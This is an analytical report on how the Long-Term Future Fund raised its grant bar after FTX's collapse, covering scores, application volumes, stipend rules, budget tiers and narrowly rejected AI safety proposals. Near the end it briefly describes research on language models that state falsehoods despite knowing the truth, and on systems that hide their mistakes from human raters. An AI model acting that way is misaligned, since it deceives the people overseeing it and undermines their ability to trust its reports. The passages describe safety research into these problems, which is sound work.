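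Open Philanthropy was changing its own standard at the same time. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist commitments, though it still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear any future bar. With FTX's money gone, it had more projects to choose from and would have to fund a smaller share of them. Open Philanthropy published *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* on 30 January 2023, about a month after the pause had ended in practice. The announcement also mentions the fall in Meta's share price and the growth of both the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's own spending. So the field would have needed a somewhat higher bar even if FTX had survived.

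To set its new bar, Open Philanthropy sorted past grants, including grants by funders connected with FTX, into tiers. It worked out how much it could spend each year to make its money last 20 to 50 years, looked at which grants it would have funded at different budgets, and then relied heavily on intuition. The LTFF moved its bar to 2.5 before this work was finished, so it can't simply have copied the result.

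Bergal and colleagues found that the first rise in the bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. The fund made about 250 grants that year. If it made them at an even pace, about 208 came before November, and the higher bar would have excluded around 58 of those.

Bergal and colleagues state that the estimate assumes the managers' scores were consistent over time, but they may not have been. A manager who wanted to fund a project in the summer of 2022 only had to get the average above 2.0, so a score of 2.3 was enough. With the bar at 2.5, the same manager might have given the same project 2.7. If this happened often, 28% is too high. Managers who know that money is short may also become stricter without noticing, and give a 2.2 in 2023 to a project that would have got a 2.6 a year earlier. In that case, the standard rose by more than the change in the bar,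 and 28% is too low.

The corresponding share at Open Philanthropy was about half. The two organisations made very different kinds of grants, and the LTFF may have had fewer grants near its old cut-off, so the difference doesn't show that the LTFF was more lenient.

Zhang described a typical applicant affected by the first rise. A student in the last years of university, or a recent graduate, from somewhere like an Ivy League college asks for money to do independent research or learn about global catastrophic risks. They have been to a few effective altruism events and seem abler than average, but nothing about them is exceptional and the managers don't find the proposal compelling. Zhang thought the median application like this would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so the fund would have approved it before November 2022 but not afterwards. Signs of unusual talent or commitment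 could still lift an application over the new bar.

### The second rise: the fund's own cash

The later increases happened because the fund expected its own cash to run short. Linch (2023) noted in August that the bar was by then above the level Bergal had chosen for the field.

This second rise had a different effect on the field, because a funder whose bar is well above the others' turns down projects that are better than some the others accept. Zhang said in September that the LTFF's standard and Open Philanthropy's had become badly misaligned in 2023, especially after June. He expected the LTFF's marginal grants to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, and thought with moderate confidence that the typical longtermist grantmaker at Open Philanthropy would agree. If he was right, longtermist donors could have done more good with the same money by moving some of it to the LTFF.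 He had a clear interest in saying so during a fundraising campaign, but the direction of his claim is hard to dispute, because the LTFF had raised its bar for lack of cash while Open Philanthropy still had plenty.

Zhang hoped the two bars would be equal again by about October. That was probably too optimistic, since in the autumn the fund was still rejecting projects that it would have accepted the next spring.

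The fund put some grants that fell between the old bar and the new one on hold instead of rejecting them. In the summer, it held roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its current bar, and Bergal expected to make several of them once the fundraising was over. The payout report for the following months doesn't show how many of these grants the fund eventually made, or how many applicants had found other money or given up by then.

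This hold and the rise to 2.9 were probably the same measure, since the applications the fund was holding back in September were those between the old bar and the new one, though no manager says so outright. If they were the same, the two rises can be combined. Out of every 100 grants the fund would have made at 2.0, 72 pass at 2.5, and 60% of those, or about 43, pass at 2.9. More than half of the grants the fund was making in mid-2022 would therefore have failed a year later. This estimate is rough because it uses grants from 2022 for the first step and from 2023 for the second, and assumes the scores are accurate.

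The second step removed more grants than the first, even though it was slightly smaller in points. We would expect this if managers tended to score projects they liked just above the bar at the time, so it is another reason to suspect that the 28% estimate is somewhat high.

Some applicants did not know their grants were on hold. A commenter on the payout report asked whether the fund had told those affected. The commenter had just spoken to an applicant who had not heard of the measure and suspected that it applied to them. A manager apologised to the applicant who had been waiting since April and said that an explanation should just have arrived.

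This mattered because applicants who know they have been rejected can take a job or look for another funder, while those who have heard nothing may keep their time free. The higher bar also slowed other decisions. One manager said the team was deliberating longer over each borderline application because it was choosing between better projects and a mistake would be more serious.

A participant in the September thread proposed that the fund publish its waitlist, with the managers' scores, so that donors could pay for those projects directly. A manager asked whether anonymous descriptions would be enough, and posted an invented one for an AI safety group in New York. The participant wanted real projects. Donors found it hard to judge the applications that other platforms had already gathered, and a public endorsement from the LTFF would have been a strong signal.

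### More applications, and better ones

The bar can also rise because more good projects are competing for the same amount of money. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022, and 90 a month in early 2023. One manager estimated that applications had increased about fivefold over the previous one to two years, but the early 2023 average was about two and a half times that of late 2021.

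Several managers thought that the applications had also improved. Habryka partly credited people finishing the SERI MATS training programme, whose applications were urgent and better than usual. Many of them wanted money to continue research they had begun there. Lawrence Chan evaluated a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. Both comments come from Linch's request for donations, and nobody outside the fund checked them. The claim is still believable, because a training programme that had grown quickly would produce more good applicants.

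Monthly applications roughly doubled between late 2021 and 2022 without raising the fund's bar, which stayed at 2.0. The fund could keep it there by spending more because the field had plenty of money, but it could no longer do so once that money was gone.

By the summer of 2023, though, the growth in applications was a large part of the problem. At 90 applications a month, a bar of 2.5 cost about $1 million a month, and the fund expected to raise only $350,000 a month without a special appeal. If costs are proportional to the number of applications, the same bar would have cost about $770,000 a month at the 2022 rate, still more than twice the expected income. At the late 2021 rate it would have cost about $390,000 a month, which the fund could nearly have paid.

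Even if donations had stayed at their 2022 level of about $617,000 a month, they would have covered only three-fifths of the cost of a 2.5 bar in 2023. This estimate assumes that every application was equally good and equally expensive. If the later ones were better, a larger share of them passed, and the growth in demand mattered more than it appears from the number of applications.

The collapse of FTX can explain some of the increase from 69 applications a month to 90, but not much of the earlier increase from 35 to 69, most of which came while the Future Fund was still making grants.

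## Did the fund make smaller grants, or fewer?

The fund made fewer grants. The number it paid each month fell by more than a third between the periods covered by its two payout reports, while the average grant stayed at about $38,000.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
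| Grants paid out | 327 | 141 |
| Acceptance rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate with desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Average grant (arithmetic) | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Grants a month (arithmetic) | 20 | 13 |
| Paid out a month (arithmetic) | $760,000 | $490,000 |

The first column uses figures from Bergal and colleagues, and the second uses figures from Zhang and colleagues.

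The difference between the two averages is too small to mean anything. If the fund paid Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant between May 2023 and March 2024, that grant alone raised the second average by about $1,300, more than the whole difference.

The acceptance rates fell by about half, more steeply than the number of grants, but the earlier rates are probably a little too high for a fair comparison. Based on its monthly averages, the fund received nearly 1,200 applications over the sixteen months. If it had accepted 37.4% of them, it would have approved about 440 grants, over 100 more than it paid for. Bergal and colleagues may have left out pending or withdrawn applications. The Long-Term Future Fund's own count for March 2022 to March 2023, 263 grants from 878 applications, gives a rate of 30%. The later rate of 19.3% is just over a third lower, which matches the fall in grants.

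The share of applications the fund rejected without a full evaluation fell from about a quarter to 18.5%. But the managers approved fewer than one in four of the applications they did evaluate fully, down from one in two.

The fund was paying out $490,000 a month, less than half of the $1 million that Linch had called ideal. At the same average grant size, $1 million a month would have paid for about 290 grants over the eleven months, roughly 150 more than the fund made. However, $1 million a month was roughly what funding at the 2.5 bar cost in the spring of 2023, when the fund was receiving about 90 applications a month. Over the eleven months it received 825, or 75 a month. If costs fell in proportion, the same bar would have required about $830,000 a month, and the fund made about 100 fewer grants than it would have liked.

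### Before and after the collapse of FTX

The first report covers the ten months before FTX collapsed and the six months after, so its average could hide a change between the two. Bergal and colleagues list 261 grants, worth $10.0 million, with the month of each decision. That is about four-fifths of the grants and the money for the whole period, enough to compare grants before and after the collapse.

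| Listed grants (counts and arithmetic from the list) | January to October 2022 | November 2022 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 164 | 97 |
| Total | $6.82 million | $3.20 million |
| Grants a month | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average grant | $41,600 | $33,000 |
| Median grant | $20,000 | $16,300 |
| Average without grants of $200,000 or more | $33,000 | $31,100 |

In the first six months after the collapse, the fund made as many listed grants a month as before, but they were smaller on average. It cut the number of grants later, when its own money was running out.

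The average fell mostly because the fund made fewer very large grants. It made six grants of $200,000 or more in the first ten months of 2022, including $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI for a new academic group and $250,000 for a large conference. In the next six months it made only one, Turner's. Without these seven grants, the averages for the two periods are within $2,000 of each other. The managers may have become more reluctant to make very large grants when money was short, but with so few of them, the change could also be due to chance.

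The split is slightly imprecise because the list gives only the month of each grant, and FTX failed partway through November. The fund may have decided on some of that month's 19 listed grants before FTX failed. The collapse interrupted the fund's grantmaking but did not immediately shrink it. The fund made only three of the listed grants in December, but 29 in March 2023, more than in any other month on the list.

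The median grant, the middle one when all are ranked by size, is about half the average in both periods because a small number of large grants took much of the money. Of the 261 grants, 26 were for $100,000 or more, and these made up 43% of the total. Another 91 were for less than $10,000. The smallest was $745 to Ardysatrio Haroen, to take part in an AI safety training programme. A reader of the fund's August 2023 post calculated that 90% of its grants were between $2,000 and $169,000.

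The number of grants is therefore a poor guide to how much the fund spent. Refusing every listed grant below $10,000 would have cut the number of grants by a third but the money spent by only 4%. To cut its spending by more than a third, as it did after April 2023, the fund had to turn down larger projects too.

Some amounts on the list don't match the longer write-ups in the same report. Solomon Sia's grant to study the regulation of prediction markets is $138,000 in the list and $71,000 in the write-up. A retreat for the winners of an alignment contest is $72,000 in the list and $54,543 in the write-up. Bergal and colleagues don't explain the differences, which add up to less than 1% of the listed total.

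For the second period, Zhang and colleagues give totals and describe six grants, which Zhang warned were probably not typical. They refer readers to EA Funds' *Grants Database* for the rest. The database covers 1,591 grants that EA Funds' four funds made between 2017 and 2025.

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* counts about 820 grants over the fund's lifetime, which average about $42,500. Excluding the 468 grants in the two payout reports leaves about 350, which average roughly $50,000. These include grants from before 2022 as well as after March 2024, so their average doesn't show whether grants became larger again after the shortage. In 2020, the average was also about $38,000, based on Bergal's figures.

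### How the fund decided what to pay people

The average grant could stay the same during a shortage because the fund based stipends on what the applicant could earn elsewhere, not on how much money it had.

Parikh describes the usual procedure in an appendix to the first payout report. Once a fund manager decides that a person is worth funding, the manager estimates what that person would earn in industry for similar work in the place where they plan to work. The manager then compares the request with 70% of that salary. If the two are close, the fund grants the request. Otherwise, the manager considers changing the amount, taking into account factors such as the applicant's track record. The fund's chair and the head of EA Funds then review the result.

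Suppose an applicant could earn $120,000 a year in industry, which makes the benchmark $84,000. The fund would probably pay a request for $80,000 and reduce one for $110,000. An applicant who asked for $50,000 might well get only that, because the fund was more likely to lower a high request than to raise a low one.

The 70% rule worked more as a maximum than as a fixed rate, and the fund saved money when applicants asked for less. Robert Miles, for example, requested a $71,000 stipend, which Zhang and colleagues considered substantially less than he could have earned elsewhere.

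Stipends varied widely because industry pay depends on where people live and what they can do. Iván Godoy received $6,000, or $1,000 a month, for six months of full-time study and alignment research, during which he also planned to start a group in Buenos Aires. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, received $180,000 for a year, or $15,000 a month.

Habryka, who used the same rule, wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves without much negotiation. He was also trying to pay enough to keep talented people from going into industry, but not so much that the fund might attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away without producing much.

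A reader of the payout report asked why the fund compared its stipends with industry pay when so many of its grantees were doing academic research. A fund manager replied that professors are partly compensated with prestige, tenure and power over their graduate students, none of which the fund could offer. This is a reasonable answer for established researchers, but it is less convincing for people at the level of a graduate student, as many of the fund's grantees were. Doctoral students get very little prestige or power and usually accept far less than 70% of an industry salary. They do get training and a degree, though, which someone working alone on a grant does not.

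A grantee also has costs that an employer would normally cover. Habryka thought that self-employed people should receive about 20% to 40% more to cover expenses such as health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If the fund paid 70% of an industry salary without this addition, the grant was worth only about 50% to 58% of that salary to the grantee. With the addition, the fund would pay 84% to 98% of the salary, but the grantee would be no better off than an employee paid 70% of it.

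### Alexander Turner's stipend

Turner's $220,000 was for a year of full-time work. He planned to study how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, and to develop shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI system its values. The fund had already given him $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021, and $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a research fellowship. In 2023 it also gave $115,411 to a five-person team he led, which worked on steering vectors, a way to change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity.

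Habryka had doubts about Turner's research directions, but he thought the work was high quality and had produced more insight than he expected. He reasoned that it was more important to reward people whose results showed he had been partly wrong to dismiss a research direction than people whose work he was already sure about.

He doesn't give the industry salary he used to set the amount. If $220,000 was 70% of that salary, the salary was about $314,000. If he also added 20% to 40% for self-employment, the salary was between $224,000 and $262,000. Both estimates are plausible for an experienced AI researcher, and Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies.

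The grant was still very large for the fund, at more than a fifth of its July 2023 reserves and about thirteen times the median grant from the months after FTX collapsed.

In his notes on the grant, Habryka admitted that he no longer knew what the right level of pay was. Lower stipends would help the fund cope with sudden losses of money, even if they drove talented people away. He could also imagine growing public concern about AI solving the problem, either by bringing in more donations or by drawing more talented people into the field, which would make them cheaper to hire.

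### Why the fund didn't simply pay less

There is little sign that the fund later reduced its rates. Logan Smith, an independent alignment researcher, received $40,000 for six months in September 2022, before FTX collapsed. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund had been supporting Smith for two years, at $40,000 every six months. This is only one person, but the comparison is useful because changes in who was applying don't affect it.

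The fund could not have kept making as many grants just by making them smaller, because many people would have refused the lower pay. To keep making 20 grants a month with the $5.36 million it paid out, it would have had to cut the average grant by 36%, to about $23,900. The same cut would have taken someone on 70% of an industry salary down to 45%, before they paid for their own insurance and payroll taxes.

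A smaller reduction was more realistic. If the fund had paid everyone 20% less and they had all accepted, the same money would have covered about 176 grants instead of 141. The managers already made some lower counter-offers, but many applicants had other options that made such a cut unattractive. Someone already at the benchmark of 70% of an industry salary would have received 56%.

Whether lower pay would have been better depends on who would have left. Losing a few grantees near the bar would have done little harm, since projects just below it were about as good in late 2023. But the people most likely to leave were those with the best offers elsewhere, and some of them were probably among the fund's strongest grantees. With a general pay cut, the fund could have lost some of these people in order to support more borderline projects.

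The fund could have made selective cuts instead, such as offering new grantees less while keeping proven researchers' pay the same. Parikh described the 70% rule as particularly common for new and unproven people, so the fund had a standard rate for them that it could lower. Neither payout report mentions a policy of selective cuts.

### Why the published totals disagree

Linch's lower total for 2022, about $10 million across 250 grants, is probably more accurate than the $12 million in the appeal. The list of grants includes 186 that the fund approved in 2022, worth $7.57 million in total. If the list is as complete for 2022 as it is overall, the fund approved about 233 grants that year, worth about $9.2 million.

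If the fund had paid out $12 million in 2022, only about $160,000 of the sixteen-month total would be left for the first four months of 2023. But the list shows 75 grants approved in those months, worth $2.46 million. The appeal may have used the sixteen-month total by mistake.

The August 2023 post on marginal grants reports 263 grants worth $9.1 million from March 2022 to March 2023, an average of $34,600. The list has 224 grants for those months, worth $8.59 million. The fund presumably left some of the missing 39 off the list because the recipients asked it to. But the missing grants average only about $13,000, compared with about $27,000 for all the grants left off at recipients' request. The fund may have counted grants by application date in one place and by decision date in the other.

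Bergal and colleagues don't say where the $12.6 million in their report's heading comes from, but the choice of total makes little difference to the average grant. The average across the 327 grants is between $37,200 and $39,800, whether calculated from that figure, the amount paid out or the amount recommended. The average for the following eleven months, $38,000, is within that range.

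## What would the fund have paid for with more money?

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* uses invented grants to show what an extra donation might have paid for in August 2023. It gives examples at five budgets, ranging from $100,000 to $10 million over six months.

### Why a fund's average grant misleads donors

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fund spends its $1 million on projects that do 10 units of good per dollar, and that the next $4 million of applications would do 3 units per dollar. If donors give the whole $4 million, the fund's average will be 4.4 units per dollar. A donor would still do more good by giving to another charity where the next dollar does 4 units, because new donations to the fund can only pay for the 3-unit projects. A donor who looks only at the fund's best grants will overestimate the value of giving to it even more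 than one who looks at the average.

Longtermist grantmakers often believed that their best grants did many times as much good per dollar as their marginal ones, so the real difference may be larger than in this example. What a donation pays for also depends on how much other people give. Zhang and Parikh described five budgets because the same $10,000 funds something better when the fund has $500,000 than when it has $4 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's two later lists describe only cases near the funding bar.

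Zhang and Parikh applied the argument to their own fund. They asked donors who thought another organisation's marginal work was better to support that organisation or save the money instead. The threshold for switching ranged from one to three times the value of the fund's own marginal work, depending on how much good the donor thought Open Philanthropy's matching money would have done elsewhere.

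This is sound advice, but to follow it, a donor would need to find out what the other organisation would do with its next dollar. Zhang offered in the comments to write a similar post for the EA Infrastructure Fund, and one appeared in October.

### How Zhang and Parikh made the list

Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score. He then added up their costs from the top down to find how much the fund would need to pay for everything above any given bar. He grouped the applications into tiers by the budget needed to reach them, and he and Zhang drew their examples at random from these tiers.

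A small invented ranking shows how the budget determines the bar.

| Application | Average score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| B | 3.1 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| C | 2.7 | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| D | 2.2 | $40,000 | $180,000 |

With $90,000, the fund can pay for A and B. If it lowers the bar to 2.5, C also passes and the total cost rises to $140,000. At a bar of 2.0, the total is $180,000.

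Each of the real budgets also includes the smaller ones, so with $1.2 million, the fund would have paid for everything in the $100,000 and $1 million tiers and $200,000 worth of projects from the $5 million tier.

The ranking was rough, especially at the top, where managers scored less carefully. The $100,000 tier is supposed to contain the best three or so of the roughly 135 average-sized grants that $5 million would buy, but some projects in the $1 million tier could easily have belonged there. The division at 2.5 should be more reliable, since that was the bar for most of the six months. Zhang and Parikh warned that the final order probably didn't match any one manager's opinion very well.

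### The five budgets

| Money for six months | Funding bar | Two AI safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety research institution ($40,000); a year's stipend for a highly recommended theoretical computer scientist to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500); a year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
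| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000); two weeks for a researcher with legal expertise to work on a paper about antitrust law and AI safety ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose ($85,000); extra human ratings for a comparison of ways to fine-tune language models ($11,000) |
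| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable research institution ($40,000); travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper ($2,000) |

August's bar of 2.9 was between the $1 million and $5 million tiers. The fund had about $1 million, including reserves and firm promises, and was trying to raise $5 million.

The other budgets were less realistic. With only $100,000 for six months, Zhang and Parikh expected many of the managers to quit and the rest to spend their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the bar for funding would have been lower than at any time in the fund's history, and the managers might have started looking for projects themselves. At any budget, they would have refused projects they expected to do harm.

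The tiers differ more in their applicants than in their subjects. For example, the top and bottom tiers both include $40,000 for someone to work at a well-regarded research institution. The top tier's applicant is a senior contractor whom the fund calls vital, while the bottom tier's is a junior engineer who would use part of the money for training.

Cost also matters. The theoretical computer scientist lives somewhere cheap and needs less than half as much money for a year as the interpretability researcher in the next tier. The physics student is new to AI safety but asks for less than $1,900 a month, so the fund would lose little if the move didn't work out.

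Applicants in the $5 million tier have shorter track records, which good supervision can partly make up for. The recent graduate, for instance, would work with a senior researcher. The computer science PhD in the $7.5 million tier had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety but had not produced substantial results, and now wanted to try a different field.

Lower tiers also include more work that helps only indirectly. With $7.5 million, the fund would have paid for a project management workshop for longtermist organisations ($10,000) and a communications firm to train their staff ($58,000). With $10 million, it would also have paid for a master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI and geopolitics ($75,000). It would also have sent the PhD student to the conference, although the managers did not think the research was particularly useful.

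The tiers mix grants for different causes. The $100,000 tier, for example, includes $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity team, though some managers and advisers would have opposed any biosecurity grant when money was that short.

Zhang and Parikh discouraged applicants from rewriting proposals to resemble the higher tiers, because a project's success depends heavily on whether the person suits it and cares about it. The one-line descriptions leave most of this out. A software developer commented that the list had made them somewhat more inclined to think their own work wasn't important enough to fund, and that they might do better to earn money and donate it. A few invented grants are weak evidence for that conclusion, since an ordinary-sounding project may have come from an exceptional applicant.

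### The typical borderline applicant

Zhang's typical borderline applicant was an able student or recent graduate with an unconvincing proposal. Some might have a fairly prominent AI safety or biosecurity researcher as a mentor and want funding to spend six to twelve months on a project that excited the mentor but not the fund's managers or advisers. Others might want to take an introductory course on AI safety. Still others might want time to read and think about which catastrophic risks were most pressing, in the hope of changing careers afterwards.

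Applications with a mentor are the hardest of these to judge. The mentor probably knows the student and the subject better than the fund does, which is a reason to defer to the mentor. But mentors may be too fond of projects that extend their own ideas, and they don't pay for the work.

A stronger track record would improve Zhang's opinion of such an applicant, while evidence of dishonesty or of reckless action without consulting others would lower it. So would rumours of bad behaviour not quite serious enough for an investigation by the Community Health team, which handles complaints about people in effective altruism. Managers need to use some information of this kind to avoid grants that do harm. But the fund generally gave rejected applicants no feedback, as Linch and calebp acknowledged, so a person could lose a grant partly because of a false rumour and never have a chance to answer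 it.

Zhang put the median application of this kind between 2.0 and 2.5, so it had little chance of meeting August's bar of 2.9. He called these applications relatively close to the current bar, perhaps because he was still thinking of July's.

This applicant is in the $7.5 million tier. If donors had given the fund exactly the $5 million it was asking for, it would still have narrowly rejected most applicants in that tier.

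### How much work lay between the old bar and the new one?

The five budgets also allow a rough estimate of how much work the higher bar excluded. Paying for everything above 2.0 would have cost about $7.5 million over six months, compared with $1 million to $5 million for everything above 2.9. The difference of $2.5 million to $6.5 million would have funded applications that would have passed before November 2022 but not in August 2023. At the fund's average grant size, that is about 70 to 175 grants every six months.

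The true figure is probably near the middle of this range. If the rise to 2.9 and the Long-Term Future Fund's hold on the bottom 40% of grants were the same change, and the held grants were as large on average as the others, the fund was still willing to spend about $3 million of the $5 million. That makes the difference about $4.5 million.

This total covers all causes. Of the nine examples in the $5 million and $7.5 million tiers, five are clearly about AI safety or governance. A sixth is a $15,000 Spanish translation of a blog series arguing that AI could make this the most important century. AI probably accounted for more than half of the money, but nine examples are too few to estimate an amount.

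In 2022 the fund spent about $5 million every six months. It would have needed about 50% more, or $7.5 million, to keep the same bar in 2023, and it had never spent that much in six months before November 2022. The range of $2.5 million to $6.5 million comes from applying the 2022 bar to the 2023 applications, which were more numerous and, according to the managers, better. It does not measure a cut in the fund's spending.

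The estimate relies on three assumptions:

- **Applications continue as before.** Zhang and Parikh assumed that the fund would keep receiving applications at a similar rate and of similar quality. In fact the rate fell by about a sixth over the following period. If costs fell in proportion, the range becomes $2.1 million to $5.4 million.
- **Managers score consistently.** By the summer of 2023 a score of 2.1 meant a rejection, and so did 1.8, so nobody had much reason to choose carefully between them. But 2.1 would have passed the old bar and 1.8 would not. The $7.5 million figure is therefore less reliable than the $5 million one.
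- **The fund pays what applicants ask for.** Managers sometimes paid less than an applicant requested. If they had reduced every grant in the range by 10%, the total would have been between $2.25 million and $5.85 million.

The cost of the 2.5 bar is also uncertain, because the figure in the fund's appeal was $6 million over six months, rather than $5 million.

Another comparison supports the lower part of the ranking. By Parikh's totals, raising the bar from 2.0 to 2.5 reduced the cost by a third, from $7.5 million to $5 million. That is reasonably close to Bergal's 28%, although her figure is a share of 2022 grants and his is a share of 2023 costs.

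### Did the examples show where the money would go?

One commenter liked the random selection but thought the chance of picking an application should have been proportional to its size. Donors care about the good done per dollar, and a large grant uses more of their dollars. In a tier with one grant of $120,000 and nine of $10,000, the large one takes 57% of the money but has only a 10% chance of being picked in a simple random draw. A fund manager replied that this was a good point.

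The published examples are small, as the commenter feared. One of the twenty is priced at $50 an hour, for a cybersecurity researcher. The other nineteen average about $37,000, almost the same as the fund's real grants, and only one costs $100,000 or more. Among the grants listed from January 2022 to April 2023, those of at least $100,000 received 43% of the money. If the applications followed the same pattern, picking twenty at random, with each one's chance proportional to its dollar amount, would have produced eight or nine of that size.

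A donor reading the August list could therefore overestimate the share of money going to conference trips and short papers, and underestimate the share going to teams, new organisations and researchers on large stipends. The examples don't show whether the large grants near the bar were better or worse value than the small ones. There are also very few examples. Moving from the $1 million budget to the $5 million one adds $4 million, and the four examples in that tier with a total price add up to $107,500, less than 3% of the increase.

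### How much more could the fund have used well?

Not all the managers thought donors should fund the whole $5 million tier. In the appeal, Habryka said the next $1.3 million, including the match, would go to some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Starting from the $1 million the fund already had, that would have covered about a third of the $5 million tier. Habryka was unsure about the value of more than about $2 million. Chan thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million.

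If Habryka was counting matching money in the $2 million as well, donations had passed the point where he became unsure by mid-September.

Habryka's doubts were partly about the fund itself. In the September question-and-answer thread, he said he supported a modest amount of extra funding because the LTFF had few staff and took even longer than Open Philanthropy to reply. He estimated that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees. The $10 million budget would have paid for about 270 average-sized grants in six months, more than twice that rate. The August list shows what the fund could afford at each budget, but not whether its managers could have handled the work.

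With more money, the fund might also have supported subjects that rarely got grants. Someone asked in the September thread about work to help non-humans in the long-term future, including digital minds. Zhang said the fund seldom, if ever, received competitive applications specialising in this, but he could imagine some succeeding if the bar fell to where he thought it should be. Parikh recalled that the fund had supported some research on digital sentience, the question of whether computer systems can have experiences that matter morally. He expected the bar to fall, and thought work in this area could then compete with AI safety work.

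The $1 million tier of the August list already has one possible example. A former research manager asks for $32,000 to take four months off, get physical therapy for a repetitive strain injury and explore a career in independent research, possibly on digital sentience.

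## Which AI safety projects did the fund narrowly turn down?

The most direct evidence is a list of ten fictionalised near misses that Caleb Parikh posted in November 2023. He based them on real applications from roughly the previous three months, when the fund's bar was at or near its peak. He chose some of the most promising, so they don't represent rejected applications in general. Nine of the ten concern AI.

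| Project | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alignment research using singular learning theory | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Finishing a PhD on reward learning and developmental interpretability | 16 months | $100,000 |
| Lie detectors for language models | 9 months | $50,000 |
| A software engineer's move into technical AI safety | 6 months | $50,000 |
| Exploring AI policy work in Washington, D.C. | 6 months | $40,000 |
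| A report encouraging investors to press companies on AI safety | 4 months | $30,000 |
| Alignment research on a language model that plays chess | Not given | $25,000 |
| Australia's resilience to a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere | 4 months | $25,000 |
| An immigration lawyer for an AI policy fellow | Not given | $10,000 |
| AI models that learn social norms | 4 months | $7,000 |

The ten projects would have cost $467,000 in total, slightly less than the fund paid out in an average month that year, with a median of $35,000. Open Philanthropy was still matching donations two to one, so about $156,000 from donors would have funded all ten. Six of the AI projects, totaling $362,000, are technical research or preparation for it. The other three, on policy and corporate governance, total $80,000.

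### What the applicants wanted to do

The lie detector project was partly about what it means for a language model to know something. A model can produce a false statement because it learned something false, or despite having learned the right answer. Only the second resembles a lie, so a detector has to tell the two apart. The applicant had written two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three of a competition at a leading machine learning conference. They had also received a smaller grant from the LTFF, and the managers judged the results fairly successful but not among the top 5% from the previous year's grantees. The fund turned down the request for another $50,000 despite this good record.

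The most expensive project was about inductive biases, the tendency of a learning method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit its training data equally well. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, offers one explanation of them. In a neural network, many different settings of the internal numbers produce almost the same behaviour. The theory describes this with a quantity called λ, which is lower for solutions that more settings can produce. To a first approximation, an idealised learner with *n* training examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of

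*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is its average error on those examples. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while another has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 49,000 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one. Some alignment researchers hope to use the theory to predict changes like this in real networks, including changes in the values a system learns. It is uncertain how well the formula describes ordinary training.

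The applicant also planned to work on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off) and on whether a system would keep its goals after reflecting on them. That is a lot for one person in a year, which may have counted against the proposal. The price, which included computing costs and living in an expensive area, may also have counted against it. The forum copy of the payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues lists a real grant of $80,000, from December 2023, for a year of full-time technical alignment research, including computing.

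The PhD student wanted $100,000 to finish the degree independently and move from the original topic towards alignment. Part of the research was on reward learning, in which a system learns what people want from their feedback. If people can see only part of what the system does, they may give the same ratings to a program that fixes its mistakes and one that hides them. More ratings of the same kind won't reveal which behaviour they wanted. The student planned to demonstrate this problem and the resulting risks. The rest of the work was on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. The student expected to publish two papers on it.

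The software engineer had spent seven years at prominent technology companies. He planned to take technical courses, run interpretability experiments on a network that plays Go, and prepare for interviews at AI safety organisations. The grant would have paid half of his previous salary. If all $50,000 was for living costs, he had been earning about $200,000 a year, and the fund's usual benchmark of 70% would have allowed him $70,000 for the six months. He asked for much less than that, so the amount was probably not the main reason the fund turned him down.

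The proposed report for investors would work only if shareholders in technology firms and chipmakers read it, decided to press the companies for safer practices, and succeeded. Some of the companies developing the most advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were privately held, so ordinary shareholders could influence them only through companies like Microsoft that had invested in them. But the applicant had three years of experience in responsible investment research and contacts who could help circulate the report. Also, $30,000 was not much for a report that needed design and promotion as well, and few people were working on this.

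### What the rejected applications had in common

All ten applications came from individuals, and most of the money was for their living costs. Several applicants were early in their careers or new to the field. The person exploring policy work in Washington had less than three years of professional experience. They planned to talk to more than fifty people in AI governance and apply for several jobs. The applicant working on social norms had just finished a master's degree and was about to start a PhD.

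Two of the applicants, the lie detector researcher and a machine learning engineer, had received LTFF grants before, but neither could count on a renewal. The engineer had spent a year on the chess project and produced a dataset and some initial analysis. The next step was to make the model play less aggressively, as a small test of whether people can get AI systems to follow general priorities.

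The policy fellow, a British citizen at a think tank in Washington, had informal job offers from the US government but needed a green card to accept one. The lawyer and fees would cost about $9,200. That looks like good value if the offers were as good as they sound, but informal offers can easily fall through.

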